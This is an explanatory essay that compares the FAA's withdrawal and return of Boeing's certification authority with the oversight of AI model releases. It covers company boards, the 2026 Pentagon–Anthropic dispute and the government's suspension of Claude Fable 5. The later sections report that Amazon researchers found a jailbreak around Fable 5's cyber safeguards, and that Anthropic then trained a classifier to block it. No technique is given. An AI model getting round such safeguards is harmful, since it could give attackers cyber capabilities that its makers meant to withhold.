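The then-new Boeing 737 MAX crashed twice, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people, according to AP News' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* (2025). In both crashes, flight-control software pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty sensor reading. Later in 2019, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX. In 2022, it did the same for the 787 because of production quality problems.

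The FAA withdrew Boeing's power to issue one kind of certificate for two models, the 737 MAX and the 787. Boeing could still certify 787s for more than two years after it lost that power for the MAX, and it kept its wider authorization throughout. The FAA renewed that authorization for three years from June 2025, before it had returned the power to certify either model.

Meanwhile the FAA's own inspectors issued the certificates. The agency already had the legal power and employed people who knew the work, so it didn't need a new law or a successor to Boeing. Airlines could keep receiving new planes while Boeing's authority was withdrawn.

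However, the 2019 withdrawal didn't match the failure behind the crashes very well. An airworthiness certificate comes at the end of production, but the dangerous software was part of the MAX's approved design, so an inspector could have confirmed that a plane was built exactly as planned and still approved it with the fault. The 2020 law dealt with design more directly. The 787 withdrawal made more sense because the problem was in how Boeing built the planes.

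Taking over final approval has limits, even for production faults. American Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s* recounts that a side door panel on a 737 MAX 9 failed in flight in January 2024. By then the FAA had been issuing the certificates for new MAX planes for more than four years. It responded by putting inspectors in the factory to watch the planes being assembled. Similarly, a committee that takes over an AI company's release decisions will achieve little if it sees only the results of tests chosen by the old executives' staff.

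### Returning the power in alternate weeks

On September 29, 2025, Boeing resumed certifying some 737 MAX and 787 planes, alternating weeks with the FAA. The FAA (2025) said the arrangement would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and check that Boeing's employees could report safety problems without fear of retribution. Such fear is a real danger among employees who certify planes, because they can delay their employer's deliveries, and Boeing has a backlog of more than 4,800 orders for the 737.

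The FAA gave Boeing full authority to issue certificates for both models from July 20, 2026. The agency said that over eight months it had seen similar findings about production quality whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. It will keep inspecting and auditing the factories.

Alternating weeks made the comparison fair because both sides certified planes from the same production lines in the same months. If Boeing's unit had been approving planes that the FAA would have stopped, the findings would probably have differed. But Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA was comparing results, so they had a strong incentive to be careful. The announcement also includes no figures, so outsiders can't tell how close the "comparable" findings were.

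The comparison provides little evidence about rare faults. Suppose Boeing certified 200 planes in its weeks, and one plane in 500 had a dangerous defect that only a careful inspector would catch. The chance that none of the 200 had the defect would be about 67%, and in that case a careless unit would have looked the same as a careful one. The FAA's continuing inspections therefore matter at least as much as the trial.

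The FAA had a sensible reason to hand the job back to Boeing, because its inspectors could do more good earlier in production. But that reason concerns how best to use inspectors, not whether Boeing deserved its authority back. A principal that is tired of doing the work can easily confuse the two questions.

### Applying the method to AI

An AI company's board could copy most of this. If its executives ignored a failed cyber test and released a model, the board could take back only their authority over models in the top cyber tier, give it to the safety committee, and say at the start what would persuade the board to return it.

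To compare the executives with the committee, the board would do better to have both judge every model separately and write down their verdicts and reasons before seeing each other's. Only the committee's verdict would count during the trial. Taking turns at releases wouldn't work because a company may release only a few such models a year. After two years, each side might have decided on four, which is too few to compare them. A company has many more serious safety alerts than releases, so the board could also let the executives' staff handle those alerts in alternate weeks.

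Those judgments would be harder to compare than inspections of a plane. Boeing and the FAA both check planes against an approved design, but AI has no equivalent. Ordinary software flaws have a common scoring system, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) points out that the industry hasn't even agreed on how to rate a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. If the executives would release a model and the committee wouldn't, both may have been careful, and the board would have no standard for telling which was wrong.

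The government also lacks anything like the FAA's inspectors. Researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models, but issuing approvals isn't an established part of their job. Anthropic has promised technical staff to work alongside government evaluators and computing power for government tests. That's helpful, but it also suggests that the government would struggle to take over from a company without that company's help.

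AI products change much faster than planes. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new safeguard for one of its models in less than three weeks. Eight months of good results might come from a system the company no longer sells. The evidence for returning authority should therefore be mostly about people. A board can check whether executives reported bad results promptly and waited for tests to finish, even if every model has since changed.

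### Choosing the new holder

Nobody who could take over release decisions is ideal:

| New holder | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The company's safety committee | Knows the company and can start at once | Depends on the company for staff and information |
| A monitor appointed by a court | Gains nothing from a release | Starts with little knowledge of the models |
| A government testing agency | Works for the public and can compare several companies | Has few staff, and politicians may lean on it |
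| A competitor | Has the expertise | Profits when the release is late |
| A large customer, such as the military | Knows how it will use the model | Wants the limits on its own use removed |

Fox's India bill failed partly because of the objection that the new holders of power would use it for themselves. That objection applies to some extent to every row, and most strongly to the last two, because a competitor or customer has a direct interest in particular decisions. A safety committee is usually the best choice for the first few weeks, if it already has access to the test results and enough staff to read them. If the committee was part of the failure, a monitor would be better.

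Governments appear in two of the rows, as a tester and as a customer. In 2026 the US government clashed with Anthropic in both roles.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The first dispute was over how the military could use Claude. Defense and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

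Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. The Pentagon held that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over the military. A Pentagon official quoted in Thubron's *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label* accused Anthropic of trying to "insert itself into the chain of command".

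Both had a point. Voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, who accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. But "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is out of date, and the department would have judged its own conduct. If Anthropic shouldn't decide how far the military may watch Americans, the obvious alternative is Congress, which could write limits that bind the department and all its suppliers.

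The supposed veto was also weaker than it sounds. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the department was using its model.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

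After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

A customer is entitled to change suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to help the department do so. But the department used a rarely invoked law against security risks instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement, as the legal blog Notice & Comment points out. In court, the government retreated from some of what it had announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department.

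### Two courts, two answers

In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it and had not given the company a chance to respond first. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued instead that it couldn't trust Anthropic. But the department had kept negotiating a contract with the company after the ban.

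In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, made under a different law. The majority held that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the company might add more and stop the model from doing national security work. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions and did not dispute the conclusions of the California case.

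The two rulings are compatible, since the California judge decided that the government had acted out of hostility and the Washington judges decided that this law didn't require Anthropic to be malicious. But the Washington ruling gives the government broad discretion. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court relied on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, push updates to it. Nearly every AI supplier meets that test, so officials can choose which one to punish, and a company that argues with them is an obvious target.

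Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

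### Who switched off Claude Fable 5

The second dispute was about safety, and the government had a better case for acting. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders. Both use the same underlying model, which is extremely good at finding and exploiting security holes, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Three days later Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

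This began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told White House officials, who encouraged him to call Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

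The Commerce Department then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order wasn't a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time. Anthropic decided to cut off Americans as well, though the government had left it very little choice.

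The two sides disagree about what happened before the order:

| | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model | It got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat |
| Response | Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | It never refused to fix anything |
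| Availability | Anthropic said that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |
| Danger | The jailbreak opened up the more advanced model's full cyber abilities | It exposed a few simple flaws that other public models could also find |

The claim about a refusal comes from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as reported in Fortune (2026). Most of the other claims come from unnamed people on each side, reported by Axios and by Fox Business in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Phone records could settle the dispute over the retreat, but they couldn't show whether Anthropic took the warning seriously. Officials had reportedly told the company that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI, so they may have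 expected it to concede sooner.

The available evidence on the danger favours Anthropic. The company tested several older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that they could identify the same flaws and that every one could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report and thought the government's response was disproportionate, because the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and gave Moussouris the report, and the government never published a rebuttal that anyone could check.

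The government's decision to act quickly was defensible. If officials believed that attackers could soon use Fable to break into banks, waiting a month for a hearing would have been foolish. Sending a letter with no details of the threat is harder to defend. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this decision followed no transparent process based on technical facts.

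The sources don't show that the order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Sacks denied it, and Amazon's warning gave officials an independent reason to act. But the government had called Anthropic's staff "nut jobs" in February, so it was bound to be suspected of revenge in June, and it could have reduced that suspicion by publishing its reasons. If the episode created a licensing regime in practice, as one person familiar with the matter told Axios, that regime had no written conditions.

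### The price of getting it back

The government returned the models in stages, as the FAA had done with Boeing's certificates. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed restricted (Fortune, 2026). Although Mythos was the less protected model, a small group of known defenders is easier to supervise than the public. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable came back the next day.

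By then Anthropic had trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier works more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. When it blocks a request to Fable, an older model answers instead. On the first day, the government could have asked for a similar arrangement in which the older model handled all cybersecurity requests and Fable kept handling everything else. Clever users would occasionally have got around the restriction, but hundreds of millions of people wouldn't have lost the product because of a flaw in one part of it.

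The FAA's reason for returning Boeing's power was related to its reason for taking it away. The test for Fable was much vaguer. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. That could mean the jailbreak no longer worked, or that Anthropic had become more cooperative.

Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models, warn it about serious jailbreaks, and set up teams to work on shared government priorities. The first two promises are closely related to the problem with Fable, but the third could cover almost anything. Anthropic may have made all three willingly, but it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and few investors would want a company whose best product the government might switch off again.

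An official who can suspend a model should therefore have to state, within a day or two, what the fault is and what evidence would end the suspension. The suspension could lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. The judge would review any secret evidence in private. The company would get its model back by fixing the stated fault, and officials couldn't add conditions later. Under these rules, the government would have had until June 26 to show a judge that Amazon's technique gave attackers something they couldn't already get from other models.
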